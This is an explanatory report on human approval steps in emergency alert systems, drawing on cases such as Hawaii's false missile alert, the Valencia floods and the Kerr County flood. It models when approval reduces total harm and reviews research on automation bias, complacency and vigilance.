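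The best-known example of such a decision is from September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He was right, but the story became public only in the 1990s.

Investigations therefore give a lopsided picture of approval. They record the false alerts that people sent and the good ones that people delayed, and hardly any of the errors that people prevented. They can establish how a particular approval step broke down and how many minutes it cost. They can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many alerts the same people handled correctly, and a count of news stories would make approvers look worse than they are. (It flatters them in another way, since a person who wrongly rejects a warning before a minor flood probably won't make the news either.)

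### Hawaii's false missile alert

Hawaii's alert of 13 January 2018 began as a drill. At about 8:05 a.m. the night-shift supervisor at the state's emergency management agency telephoned the day shift, pretended to be from US Pacific Command, and played a recording about an incoming missile. The recording opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included "This is not a drill". The warning officers who heard it understood that it was an exercise, except for one who later said he had believed it was real. That officer selected the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" on the confirmation prompt.

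At 8:07, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an inbound ballistic missile, with instructions to seek shelter immediately. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US alerting systems, later reconstructed what happened next:

- By about 8:10, the agency had confirmed with Pacific Command that there was no missile.
- At about 8:12, staff cancelled the alert. This stopped its retransmission, but it sent no correction to the phones that had already received it.
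- At 8:20, the agency posted on Facebook and Twitter that there was no threat.
- At 8:24, Governor David Ige passed the message on through his own Twitter account. He later admitted that he hadn't known his login details.
- At 8:45, the agency finally sent a correction to phones, 38 minutes after the alert.

The agency knew within about three minutes that the alert was false, but took another 35 to send a correction by the same route. It had never planned for a false alert and had no correction ready. Staff had to write one, work out which official message category it belonged to, and load it into the system. They also consulted FEMA, although the state didn't need FEMA's permission. In its final report in April 2018, the Commission blamed the alert on human error and inadequate safeguards, and the slow correction largely on this lack of preparation.

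The safeguards were weak. The day-shift supervisor had misunderstood which shift the drill was for, and so wasn't in place to oversee it. Staff used the same software for tests and live alerts, and one person could send either. The confirmation box resembled an approval step, but the officer sending the alert was also the one who confirmed it. He was already convinced that a missile was coming, so he had no reason to click no.

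Hawaii fired the officer, and the head of the agency resigned. The state's investigation reported that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before, but the Commission's report suggests that he was only part of the problem. An agency that could warn a whole state of a missile attack should have expected that someone would occasionally mishear a call. Hawaii has since required a second person to confirm such alerts.

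### Los Angeles County: a correct approval and a lost map

On the afternoon of 9 January 2025, while several other large wildfires were burning, the Kenneth Fire broke out near the western edge of Los Angeles County. Staff prepared an evacuation warning for the surrounding neighbourhoods, but at about 4 p.m. it went to phones across the county, which has nearly 10 million residents. The warning referred only to "your area" and didn't name the fire, so people dozens of miles away couldn't tell that it wasn't meant for them. A correction followed about 20 minutes later.

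An investigation by the office of Robert Garcia, a member of Congress from Long Beach, found that county staff had drawn the correct area on the map and saved it in software made by Genasys. The outline then failed to reach IPAWS, the federal gateway, probably because of a network disruption. Without an outline, the alert went to the entire county, and the software didn't warn the operator that anything was missing. Genasys added safeguards afterwards.

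The main cause was therefore software, although people had written the vague message and had accepted a system that sent an alert to everyone if its map was missing. This finding is somewhat uncertain because Garcia's staff relied heavily on what the county, the company and federal agencies told them, and the network disruption is the most likely explanation but has not been proven. More stray alerts reached phones over the following days, which Garcia's staff attributed to cell towers that were overloaded or coming back into service after the fires.

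An approver can only judge what is on the screen. Here the screen showed the right alert for the right place, so looking more carefully would have changed nothing. Something similar happened in June 2017, when seismologists corrected the recorded location of an earthquake that had struck near Santa Barbara in 1925. They entered the change correctly, but the notification software couldn't handle a date that old, turned 1925 into 2025, and sent a notice of a new earthquake, according to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017).

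People have caused similar confusion without a software fault. The seismologist John Vidale told reporters in 2017 that officials running a training exercise had once sent a notice of a magnitude 8 earthquake in Southern California because they forgot to switch their system to its training settings. In October 2023, the MyShake app woke people at 3:19 a.m. with a test planned for 10:19, after what a spokesman called a time-zone mix-up. Engineers could have set up all of these systems to catch the mistake, so it is often a matter of taste whether to call the result human error or a design fault.

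### Valencia: three hours in a meeting

An alert can be late because the people with the power to warn don't yet know about the danger, or because they know but take a long time to decide. Approval causes the delay only when somebody has prepared or requested a warning and it waits for an authorised person to agree. In practice these causes overlap, and officials under investigation have good reason to prefer one explanation to another.

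The floods of 29 October 2024 killed about 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The main events of the day, as the criminal investigation and the agencies' own records have established them, were these:

- At 7:36 a.m., Spain's weather agency issued a red warning, its highest level, for extreme rain in parts of the province.
- At 5 p.m., the regional government's emergency committee met. Emergency staff later testified that they raised the idea of a phone alert early in the meeting.
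- At 6:43 p.m., the river authority emailed that 1,686 cubic metres of water per second were coming down the Poyo ravine, which runs through densely populated suburbs.
- At 8:11 p.m., the regional government sent the phone alert, which told people to avoid travelling in the province.

By then many of the victims had drowned or were trapped in garages, cars and ground-floor homes. The message also didn't tell people to move to a higher floor, which those near the ravine most needed to know.

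The regional government has blamed missing information. The river authority sent no email about the flow in the Poyo between 4:13 and 6:43 p.m., while the water was rising extremely fast. If the committee depended on those emails, the gap could explain why it didn't grasp the danger to the suburbs earlier in the afternoon. But the gap can't explain the 88 minutes between the second email and the alert. The river authority also wasn't the only source of information. Water had been flooding the inland town of Utiel since around midday, and thousands of people had called the emergency number.

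Much of the rest looks like slow decision-making. Witnesses have described a long discussion about whether to send an alert, which places it should cover, how to word it, and whether the regional government could legally tell people to stay indoors. The committee was also partly focused on a dam that might fail, when the ravine was already flooding towns. Salomé Pradas, the regional minister responsible for emergencies, was at the meeting and had the authority to send the alert, and no rule required her to get anyone else's approval.

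One of the most contested questions in the case is whether she waited for it anyway. Carlos Mazón, then the regional president, spent much of the afternoon at lunch with a journalist and reached the emergency centre only after the alert had gone out. Many of the victims' relatives suspect that officials delayed the alert until they could consult him. Mazón has said he played no part in the decision. If the relatives are right, Valencia had an unofficial approval step on top of the legal one, and it depended on someone who was hard to reach.

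In March 2025 Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, an investigating judge in Catarroja, named Pradas and her former deputy Emilio Argüeso as formal suspects, on possible charges of negligent homicide and injury. Both deny wrongdoing. The judge wrote that the deaths could have been avoided, unlike the damage to property, and that the alert was late and badly worded. Mazón announced his resignation in November 2025 but kept his seat in the regional parliament, so only the region's high court could investigate him. A year after the flood the case was still under investigation, and no trial had tested the judge's view of the alert.

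### Kerr County: "stand by"

The Texas case, which was recorded, comes closest to pure approval delay. At 4:22 a.m. on 4 July 2025, with the Guadalupe River rising rapidly, a volunteer firefighter radioed the Kerr County sheriff's dispatchers to ask whether they could use CodeRED, the county's telephone alert service, to tell people in Hunt to find higher ground or stay home. The dispatcher told him to stand by because a supervisor had to approve it. Local broadcasters later reported that some residents received a CodeRED message roughly an hour after the request, and that others got nothing until after 10 a.m. More than 100 people died in the county, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a summer camp for girls on the river.

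The recording shows that the request had to wait, but not how long the supervisor took. It would be wrong to attribute the whole hour's delay to approval, because somebody then had to write the message and the service had to work through its list of numbers.

Missing information explains less here than in Valencia. The National Weather Service had issued a flood watch the previous afternoon and a flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m., which set off alerts on phones in the area. At 4:03 it declared a flash flood emergency, its most serious level. The county lacked good local information, with no sirens on that stretch of river and few gauges. But its officials had access to a clear warning three hours before the firefighter's call.

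The people who could have acted weren't available. The county's emergency management coordinator told state legislators at a hearing that he had been ill and asleep. The sheriff was also asleep until after 4 a.m., and the county judge, its top elected official, was out of town. Kerr County had permission to send its own alerts through IPAWS, which would have reached phones whether or not their owners had signed up, but it sent none in the critical hours. A dispatcher couldn't send even a CodeRED message without permission and had to look for a supervisor in the middle of the night.

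Texas lawmakers responded with new rules on camp safety and money for flood sirens. Families of girls who died have sued Camp Mystic, mainly over how it prepared for floods and when it evacuated. The lawsuits are unlikely to determine how much harm the wait for a supervisor caused.

A faster approval would have helped only people who were still safe at 4:22 and whose numbers were in the CodeRED system. Upstream, water had already reached some of the camp's cabins. The county could have gained more time by having CodeRED messages sent automatically whenever the Weather Service declared a flash flood emergency. The message would then have started going out at 4:03, before the firefighter asked for it. Tying the messages to the earlier flash flood warning would have gained another three hours, but people would also have been called in the middle of the night for many floods that never reached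 them. The choice between the two rules depends on whether those false alerts would do more harm than the delay.

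## When does an approval step reduce total harm?

An approver reduces harm by stopping false alerts, but causes harm by rejecting true ones and delaying the alerts they approve. An agency can estimate whether the step reduces total harm if it knows how often its alarms are true, how well the approver tells true alarms from false ones, and how much harm a delay causes. This estimate leaves out reasons for approval unrelated to errors, such as a mayor's legal power to order an evacuation.

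### Two detectors in a row

In a cockpit or a power-plant control room, an automatic monitor tracks the instruments and raises an alarm. A person then looks at the data, decides whether the alarm is right, and acts. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement with signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can tell a real signal from noise. They treated the machine and the person as two detectors whose noisy evidence partly overlaps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, and warns that inattention, weak motivation and poor training can all make people miss the cues.

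In a warning system with an approval step, the two detectors work in series. The machine raises an alarm, and the public receives an alert only if the approver passes it. Adding costs and delay to this picture takes six quantities:

- PPV is the share of the machine's alarms that are true.
- *a* is the chance that the approver passes a true alarm.
- *b* is the chance that the approver passes a false one.
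- *C* is the cost of a false alert.
- *L* is the harm that a prompt, correct alert averts.
- *D* is the part of *L* lost while people wait for approval.

*C*, *L* and *D* must be in the same unit, such as money or injuries.

Suppose the machine sends its alarms straight to the public. A true alarm averts *L* and a false one costs *C*, so the average benefit of an alarm is:

PPV × *L* − (1 − PPV) × *C*

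With an approver, a true alarm gets through with chance *a* and averts only *L* − *D*, because it is late. A false alarm gets through with chance *b*. The average benefit becomes:

PPV × *a*(*L* − *D*) − (1 − PPV) × *bC*

Approval pays when the second amount is larger than the first. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives the condition:

**(1 − PPV)(1 − *b*)*C* > PPV[(1 − *a*)*L* + *aD*]**

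An approval step reduces total harm when the harm it prevents by stopping false alerts is greater than the harm it causes by rejecting some true alerts and delaying the rest.

### Three worked cases

The numbers here are hypothetical. In every case, half of the machine's alarms are true (PPV = 0.5) and a false alert causes 1 unit of harm.

| Case | *a* | *b* | *L* | *D* | Harm prevented per alarm | Harm caused per alarm | Does approval pay? |
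|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful approver, moderate hazard | 0.95 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Careful approver, deadly hazard | 0.95 | 0.4 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.74 | No |
| Deferential approver, moderate hazard | 0.99 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.07 | No |

In an example with 100 alarms for the moderate hazard, 50 are false, and the careful approver stops 30 of these, which prevents 30 units of harm. Of the 50 true alarms, the approver wrongly rejects 2.5 on average, which adds 12.5 units of harm, and delays the other 47.5, which adds just under 5. The approver therefore prevents nearly twice as much harm as they cause.

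For the deadly hazard, the approver makes the same mistakes, but rejecting 2.5 correct alerts now causes 50 units of harm, more than the 30 units that rejecting false alerts prevents. Approval would therefore do more harm than good even if it took no time. An approver with this record helps only if a correct alert prevents less than 12 times the harm that a false one causes, and any delay lowers that limit.

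The common instinct that the gravest alerts need the most careful sign-off is sound where a false alert would also do great harm, as with Hawaii's missile warning or an order to evacuate a city. The case for careful sign-off is much weaker for a phone alert that tells people to get under a table, because a false one would only frighten most of them and interrupt them for half a minute.

The deferential approver almost never rejects a true alarm but lets through nine out of ten false alarms. If an approver passes everything, *a* and *b* are both 1, the left side of the condition is zero, and the only remaining term is PPV × *D*, the harm from the delay.

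Signal detection theory treats a person's ability to tell true alarms from false ones separately from the amount of evidence they require before approving. If the careful approver kept the same skill but required less evidence, so that they passed 99 percent of true alarms, they would pass about 67 percent of false ones under the theory's usual assumptions. Approval would still reduce total harm, because the harm it prevented (0.17) would exceed the harm it added (0.07). Leniency alone therefore doesn't explain why the deferential approver in the table does worse. They are also less able to tell true alarms from false ones, as someone might be who had more or less stopped looking.

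An approver's error rates, *a* and *b*, depend partly on the machine they work with, so an agency can't measure them once and treat them as fixed. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggested that people need less evidence to decide there is a problem when an automated aid reports one, and more when it doesn't, but adjust by less than they should. Testing an approver without the machine could therefore give the wrong values.

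An agency can also use the condition to judge when it should consider removing the step. With the careful approver and the moderate hazard, approval no longer reduces total harm once more than about 63 percent of the machine's alarms are true. Improving the software can therefore make the approval step harmful, even though the approver does the job as well as before.

### What the approver can't put right

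Requiring approval can lower the share of hazards the public is warned about but can't raise it, because an approver who sees only alarms can't catch hazards the machine misses. If the machine detects 77 percent of hazards, as ShakeAlert did by one count, and the approver passes 95 percent of true alarms, the public is warned of about 73 percent of hazards.

An approver can still reduce misses indirectly if engineers make the machine more sensitive and rely on the approver to remove the extra false alarms. According to Sorkin and Woods, the usual practice was to set the machine's threshold to the level that would be best if it worked alone. They found that this doesn't give the best result for the machine and the person together, and that choosing the threshold with the person's workload in mind could bring large gains.

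Another illustrative example shows why. Take 100 real hazards, the moderate-hazard costs and the careful approver, and compare two settings of the machine:

| Machine setting | Hazards detected | False alarms | Net benefit without approver | Net benefit with approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 80 | 320 | 340 |
| Sensitive | 95 | 190 | 285 | 366 |

Adding an approver changes the better setting from strict to sensitive, and the public then hears about 90 of the 100 hazards instead of 76. An agency that adds an approver but keeps the strict setting gets less than half of the possible gain.

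But with the sensitive machine, the approver has to check 285 alarms instead of 160, and two thirds of the 285 are false. If the extra work tires the approver enough that they pass 54 percent of false alarms instead of 40 percent, the sensitive setting loses its advantage over the strict one. Workload affects the result about as much as the software does, which is presumably why Sorkin and Woods gave it so much attention.

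An approver also adds little if they rely on the same evidence as the machine. *Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* reports an experiment in which people watched a system for abnormal states, with the help of an automatic alarm, while doing a tracking task. Sometimes the person and the alarm had separate information, sometimes their information partly overlapped, and sometimes one set depended on the other. The more their information overlapped, the worse the pair became at telling normal states from abnormal ones.

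A seismologist shown only the five bad readings behind the false Nevada alert would have been checking the software's conclusion against the same evidence the software used. They might still have noticed that the traces looked wrong, since a person and a program can interpret the same data differently. But to discover that the ground hadn't moved, they would have needed data from another station on another line, or a report from someone in Carson City.

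In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) reached a similar conclusion by using information theory to calculate how much of an outcome depends on the person and how much on the machine. In their example, autonomous weapons, the person's share was often low, even when the person had major functions to perform. Someone with full authority to override a system may barely affect what happens if all their information comes from that system. The model leaves out time, so it can show that an approver contributes almost nothing, but not that the approver causes harmful delay.

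### Seconds, minutes and hours

Earthquakes, tornadoes and river floods differ both in how much warning time a check uses up and in how often alarms are true. The table below shows the longest check that would still reduce total harm, again using the careful approver (*a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.4) and a harm of 1 per false alert. It makes the simplifying assumption that the benefit of an alert grows evenly with lead time.

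| Hazard | Lead time | Share of alerts that are true | Longest useful check, *L* = 5 | Longest useful check, *L* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake (ShakeAlert) | Seconds | 93–99% | None | None |
| Tornado (United States) | About 9 minutes | About 25% | About 3 minutes | About 23 seconds |
| River flood (Japan) | Up to 3 hours | 41% | About 23 minutes | None |

Earthquakes are the easiest case to settle, because even an approver who never made a mistake would do harm by delaying real alerts. Approval by such a person would reduce total harm only if (1 − PPV)*C* were greater than PPV × *D*, where *C* is the harm from a false alert and *D* is the harm from delaying a real one. At ShakeAlert's PPV of 93 to 99 percent, *D* would have to be less than about 8 percent of *C* at the low end of that range and about 1 percent at the high end. But if the Nevada earthquake had been real, a ten-second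 check would have used up all of Carson City's warning and most of Reno's.

Tornadoes leave minutes to check a warning, and far more of the warnings are false, so an approver has more to catch. The 25 percent figure is rough, however, because it describes warnings that forecasters have already judged. A radar algorithm publishing on its own might not do as well. If its alarms were true less often, a longer check would be worthwhile.

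Twenty-three seconds is very little time to study a storm, but forecasters have usually been watching it before an algorithm flags anything, so their judgement needn't add much delay. They also have evidence that the algorithm may lack. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) lists environmental conditions, reports from the ground and knowledge of how storms develop, along with "gut or instinct". Forecasters can also issue a warning when no algorithm has raised an alarm, so they do more than reject alarms. The series model therefore understates the tornado forecaster's contribution. It would fit much better if software drafted every warning and the forecaster only approved or rejected it.

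River floods seem well suited to an approval step because there are often hours to review a warning before the flood arrives. The Japan Meteorological Agency calculates flood risk for about 20,000 rivers by estimating how rain runs off the land and down each channel, and its public risk map uses predictions up to three hours ahead. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties and Economic Losses?*, report that the agency's flood warnings detected 80 percent of floods in 2012 and 95 percent in 2017, while the share of warnings that were true rose from 17 to 41 percent. The remaining 59 percent of warnings in 2017 were false, which leaves many that an approver could stop.

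For a flood that threatens many lives, though, no check in the table reduces total harm, whatever its length. The approver rejects one true alarm in 20, and each would have averted 20 units of harm. That loss would outweigh the benefit of the check even if the check took no time. More time helps mainly because it lets the approver make fewer of these mistakes. They can phone someone who lives by the river, compare a second gauge, or hold a doubtful alarm for ten minutes and look again instead of rejecting it. If this raised *a* from 0.95 to 0.99, a check of about six minutes would reduce total harm even at *L* = 20.

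The analysis so far assumes the delay is a few predictable minutes, but *D* is an average, and rare long delays can account for most of it. Suppose the approver for the moderate hazard normally answers promptly but can't be reached for one true alarm in 20, and the whole benefit of that alert is lost. The harm the approval step causes then rises from 0.17 to 0.29 per alarm, almost as much as the 0.30 it prevents. Long delays do happen, as they did in Kerr County and Valencia, and they can use up the time even when a flood leaves an agency three hours for a careful check.

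### How much harm does a false alert do?

The biggest uncertainty in the condition is *C*, which includes the time people lose. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that people in the United States spent 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under county-wide tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004. Many of them probably carried on with what they were doing, so the real loss may have been smaller. Forecasters now warn for areas smaller than counties, but false warnings are still common. Graham (2026), in *From Vision to Value*, counts 3,014 US tornado warnings in 2025. If the usual 70 to 75 percent were false, there were more than 2,000 false warnings that year.

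The larger worry is that people who have received several false alerts will ignore a true one, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. If this effect is real, a false alert also reduces how much harm later correct alerts can prevent.

The strongest evidence that false alarms increase harm comes from tornado casualties. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. They estimated that similar tornadoes would cause 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. After the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, the Weather Service found that frequent sirens had left many residents desensitised or complacent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter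 notice*.

Simmons and Sutter didn't observe how people responded to warnings. Areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that also make tornadoes deadlier, and a regression can adjust only for measured differences.

Trainor and colleagues measured behaviour more directly by interviewing people within a month of a tornado warning. In counties with higher false alarm ratios, people were less likely to have taken shelter or otherwise protected themselves. Yet they didn't seem to know that their warnings were often false. Nearly 65 percent rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false, and a person's own rating didn't predict whether they acted. It is hard to see how a record people are unaware of could discourage them, but they may react to experience without keeping count, or the counties may differ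 in some other way. The researchers urged "significant caution".

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, then found no such link in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county didn't predict whether they took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act. But the surveys could easily have missed a real effect, because so few respondents lived in counties with low false alarm ratios. The average respondent lived in a county where about 87 percent of tornado warnings had been false, and about 30 percent lived in counties where every warning had been false.

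Research on floods in Japan is just as divided. Kotani and colleagues found that places with higher false alarm ratios suffered more deaths, injuries and property damage in the 2018 floods. However, they had only four ratios for 127 municipalities, one for each prefecture. Those ratios came from the 2018 floods themselves because no earlier figures were public. Other differences between the four prefectures could have produced the same pattern.

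Surveys of Japanese residents have asked about perceived false alarms instead. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* found no significant effect among 419 people in Chiba during heavy rain in 2023. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed 997 people in Kyushu and found that those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate, though their perceptions weren't clearly related to the actual number of false alarms. The effect was weaker among people who felt pleased or at ease when a flood didn't come. If that holds up, an agency could lower *C* by changing how it explains false alerts afterwards, without issuing fewer of them.

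A cry-wolf effect seems likely for some hazards and places, but its size is very uncertain and probably smaller than many forecasters fear. Its size matters most where the benefits and harms of approval are nearly equal. For the deadly hazard in the worked cases, approval does not reduce total harm when a false alert does 1 unit of harm, but starts to at about 2.5 units. An agency could defend keeping its approver if it believes the tornado death figures, or removing them if it believes the southeastern surveys.

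Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and lead time affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the Weather Service couldn't save lives just by trading more false alarms for more detected tornadoes, or the reverse. An approver who only makes the system stricter makes the same trade, but one who can tell true alarms from false ones avoids much of it by removing false alerts while losing few true ones.

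Missed hazards may also damage trust. A 2015 survey by Ripberger and colleagues, as summarised by Kotani and colleagues, found that people in tornado-prone areas with more misses perceived more of them. It also found that those who perceived more misses trusted the Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less willing to act on future warnings. The Japanese flood data showed no such harm from misses. Where misses do reduce trust, rejecting a true alarm causes more harm than *L*, because the people who weren't warned may also pay less attention to the next alert.

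## What is automation bias, and what causes it?

The deferential approver in the worked cases let through nine out of ten false alarms. People in experiments have come close to that rate, even when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted the machine. Psychologists began studying this deference in the 1990s in simulated cockpits, because computers had taken over much of a pilot's monitoring.

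### An engine fire with no other sign of fire

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes an experiment with 25 airline pilots who were used to highly automated aircraft. While flying a simulator, they saw a message that one engine was on fire, but no other instrument showed a fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of an engine fire, yet virtually all of them shut the engine down.

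That was a commission error. The pilots also made omission errors, overlooking roughly half of the failures that triggered no alert, such as a new altitude that never loaded into the flight computer.

Some pilots later remembered signs of trouble that had never appeared. They seem to have known that a real fire would show up elsewhere in the cockpit, and their memories filled in the missing signs. It isn't clear whether they believed they saw these signs at the time or only when they had to explain their decisions.

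This experiment can't show how much of the problem came from the automation, because no pilots flew the same flights without it. The pilots who were tested might have missed some of the same events anyway. Deciding to shut down an engine is also much easier in a simulator, where a mistake puts nobody in danger.

### Students with accurate gauges in view

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, made the missing comparison between people working with and without a computer aid. They gave 80 students a simple flight task, and half of them had the aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

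Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. For half of the students, a computer aid also announced these events and recommended which button to press.

Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, gave no message for six, and made a wrong recommendation for the other six. The researchers told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

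| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the 6 events the aid didn't announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid noticed about 97 percent of the six unannounced events, while those with it noticed about 59 percent. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six of its wrong recommendations.

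The students could see the correct raw data the whole time, on gauges they knew to be accurate, so ambiguity can't explain their mistakes. A forecaster who accepts a wrong tornado detection, by contrast, may have been looking at an ambiguous radar image, and someone else might have made the same call. Both groups also faced the same unannounced events, which makes it hard to blame the extra misses on a dull task or careless students.

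Skitka's figures show that the students with the aid outperformed those without it across all 100 events, even though the aid caused new errors. The 1999 paper's abstract states the reverse, which is true of the events the aid got wrong.

The students were earning course credit and nothing bad happened if they pressed the wrong button, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to a warning centre. The aid also got 12 events in 100 wrong, which is a lot for software that an agency would trust with public alerts.

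### Skipping the check, or ignoring what it shows

Mosier and colleagues explain automation bias as a shortcut in which people use the automated cue instead of carefully seeking and weighing information themselves. A person taking this shortcut might never look at the gauges, or might read them and decide that the computer is more likely to be right.

Skitka tried to separate these possibilities with written scenarios that gave people both kinds of evidence. In one, 70 students imagined flying a damaged airliner. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, as the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges changed and the nearest airport was either close or far away.

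The average score was 0.01 on a scale from +1 (always following the computer) to −1 (always following the gauges). Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable. Two more scenarios, about a car and a nuclear reactor, gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. The students showed no general tendency to dismiss the other evidence once they had it, so Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mostly because they don't check that evidence.

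The averages hide some variation, though. In the airliner scenario, the students fell into two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. An agency with one approver on duty relies on that person's judgment, which may differ from the average. The scenarios also stated exactly how reliable each source was, which an approver seldom knows.

The reactor and car scenarios suggested another reason people might follow a computer's alarm. When only one source indicated a problem, students tended to act, whether that source was the computer or the gauges. With the reactor, the average was 0.36 when only the computer indicated a shutdown and −0.38 when only the gauges did. Some of what looks like deference to automation may therefore be a preference for acting. An approver with a draft alert also chooses between acting, by releasing it, and doing nothing, by rejecting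 it.

Skitka calls this preference a bias, but it may be partly sensible. Suppose a computer that is right 80 percent of the time indicates that the reactor is overheating, and gauges that are right 90 percent of the time indicate that it isn't. If overheating and normal running were equally likely beforehand, and the two sources make mistakes independently, the computer is right in about 31 percent of such conflicts. Shutting down then makes sense if missing a real problem would do more than about 2.25 times the harm of a needless shutdown. A release of radioactivity would surely qualify. (Real overheating is much rarer than that, which would raise the figure.)

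### Attention moves elsewhere

A related problem is complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less than they should and so miss its failures. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. Complacency concerns how closely a person monitors the automation, while automation bias concerns the decisions they make with its help. For example, someone who has stopped looking at the seismograms is complacent, and may release a false alert as a result.

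On this account, people shift their attention away from raw data that the automation seems to have covered, mainly when they have other work to do. People who only watch an automated system usually notice its failures much more often than people who are also steering or managing fuel. In one experimental study that Parasuraman co-wrote, air traffic controllers had software that predicted when aircraft would come too close to each other. When the software failed to predict a conflict, the controllers who also missed it had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it.

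Skitka's results fit this account only partly. If the students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have kept the symbol on target better than the other group. They didn't, and both groups reported the same effort and difficulty. Perhaps the joystick task was too crude to pick up the difference, or perhaps some of their attention lapsed.

People who look at the right data don't always take it in. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss experiments in which people diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, using an aid that sometimes gave a wrong diagnosis. The researchers could see which readings each person opened. Some people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had skipped the readings that would have exposed it, but others had opened all of them. Those others may have trusted the aid more than the readings, or looked at the readings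 without really processing them.

This complicates Skitka's conclusion that people mainly fail to check. The students in her scenarios had to show that they understood the conflict before they could continue, so they could hardly look without noticing it. A duty officer with six windows open doesn't have to pass such a test. An agency that logs which screens its approvers open could tell who skipped a check, but not who looked at the radar image while thinking about something else.

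### Learning to trust, and leaving it to the machine

After a long run of correct output, people come to see checking as a waste of time. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to "learned carelessness", in which people who take a risk and suffer no harm become more willing to take it again. An approver who skips a check saves effort and, if the alert turns out to be sound, has no reason to regret it. The approver may then skip more checks, and only a failure they notice is likely to interrupt the habit.

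In 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who monitored automation with constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people whose automation alternated between more and less reliable periods. Consistent performance seems to make people stop checking, which is awkward because engineers generally try to make warning software as consistent as possible.

But the trust people report can't fully explain automation bias. The students in Skitka's study underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent, and still missed two fifths of the events it left out. Like the people who didn't know how often their local tornado warnings were false, they seem to have responded to experience without keeping an accurate count.

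A person may also treat the machine as a colleague who has taken on part of the job. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and about 0.6 for commission errors. These correlations are fairly strong, but the students answered the questions after the task, so some may have been explaining their own performance. In Skitka's next experiment, adding a second person to the crew didn't reduce errors, so people may also off-load responsibility onto each other.

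These mechanisms can operate together, and one could easily lead to the next. An approver might trust a good system, then pay less attention to its alerts, and eventually see checking as the system's job. The evidence is strongest for reduced attention, because researchers have measured where people look and what they miss. There is much less evidence about responsibility.

### Long watches

Attention also fades when little happens, with or without automation. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter after that.

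In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from this kind of research that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens. That somewhat overstates Mackworth's findings, since his observers still caught most of the jumps in the second hour. But they knew exactly what to look for and that more jumps would come before the session ended, whereas a tsunami scientist may work many night shifts without a major earthquake.

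Bainbridge accepted that an alarm that sounds when the software detects something removes most of the need for this kind of watching, but asked who would notice if the alarm itself stopped working. To catch a hazard that the software had missed, the approver would have to be watching the raw observations, which is the task people do badly. Fading attention therefore adds mainly to omission errors. Making operators write down the readings doesn't reliably keep them attentive because, as Bainbridge observed, people can write numbers without noticing what they are.

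### Rare errors

An approver who checks alarms one at a time has a different problem, which is that a good system rarely makes errors. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often it was there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants in that study missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

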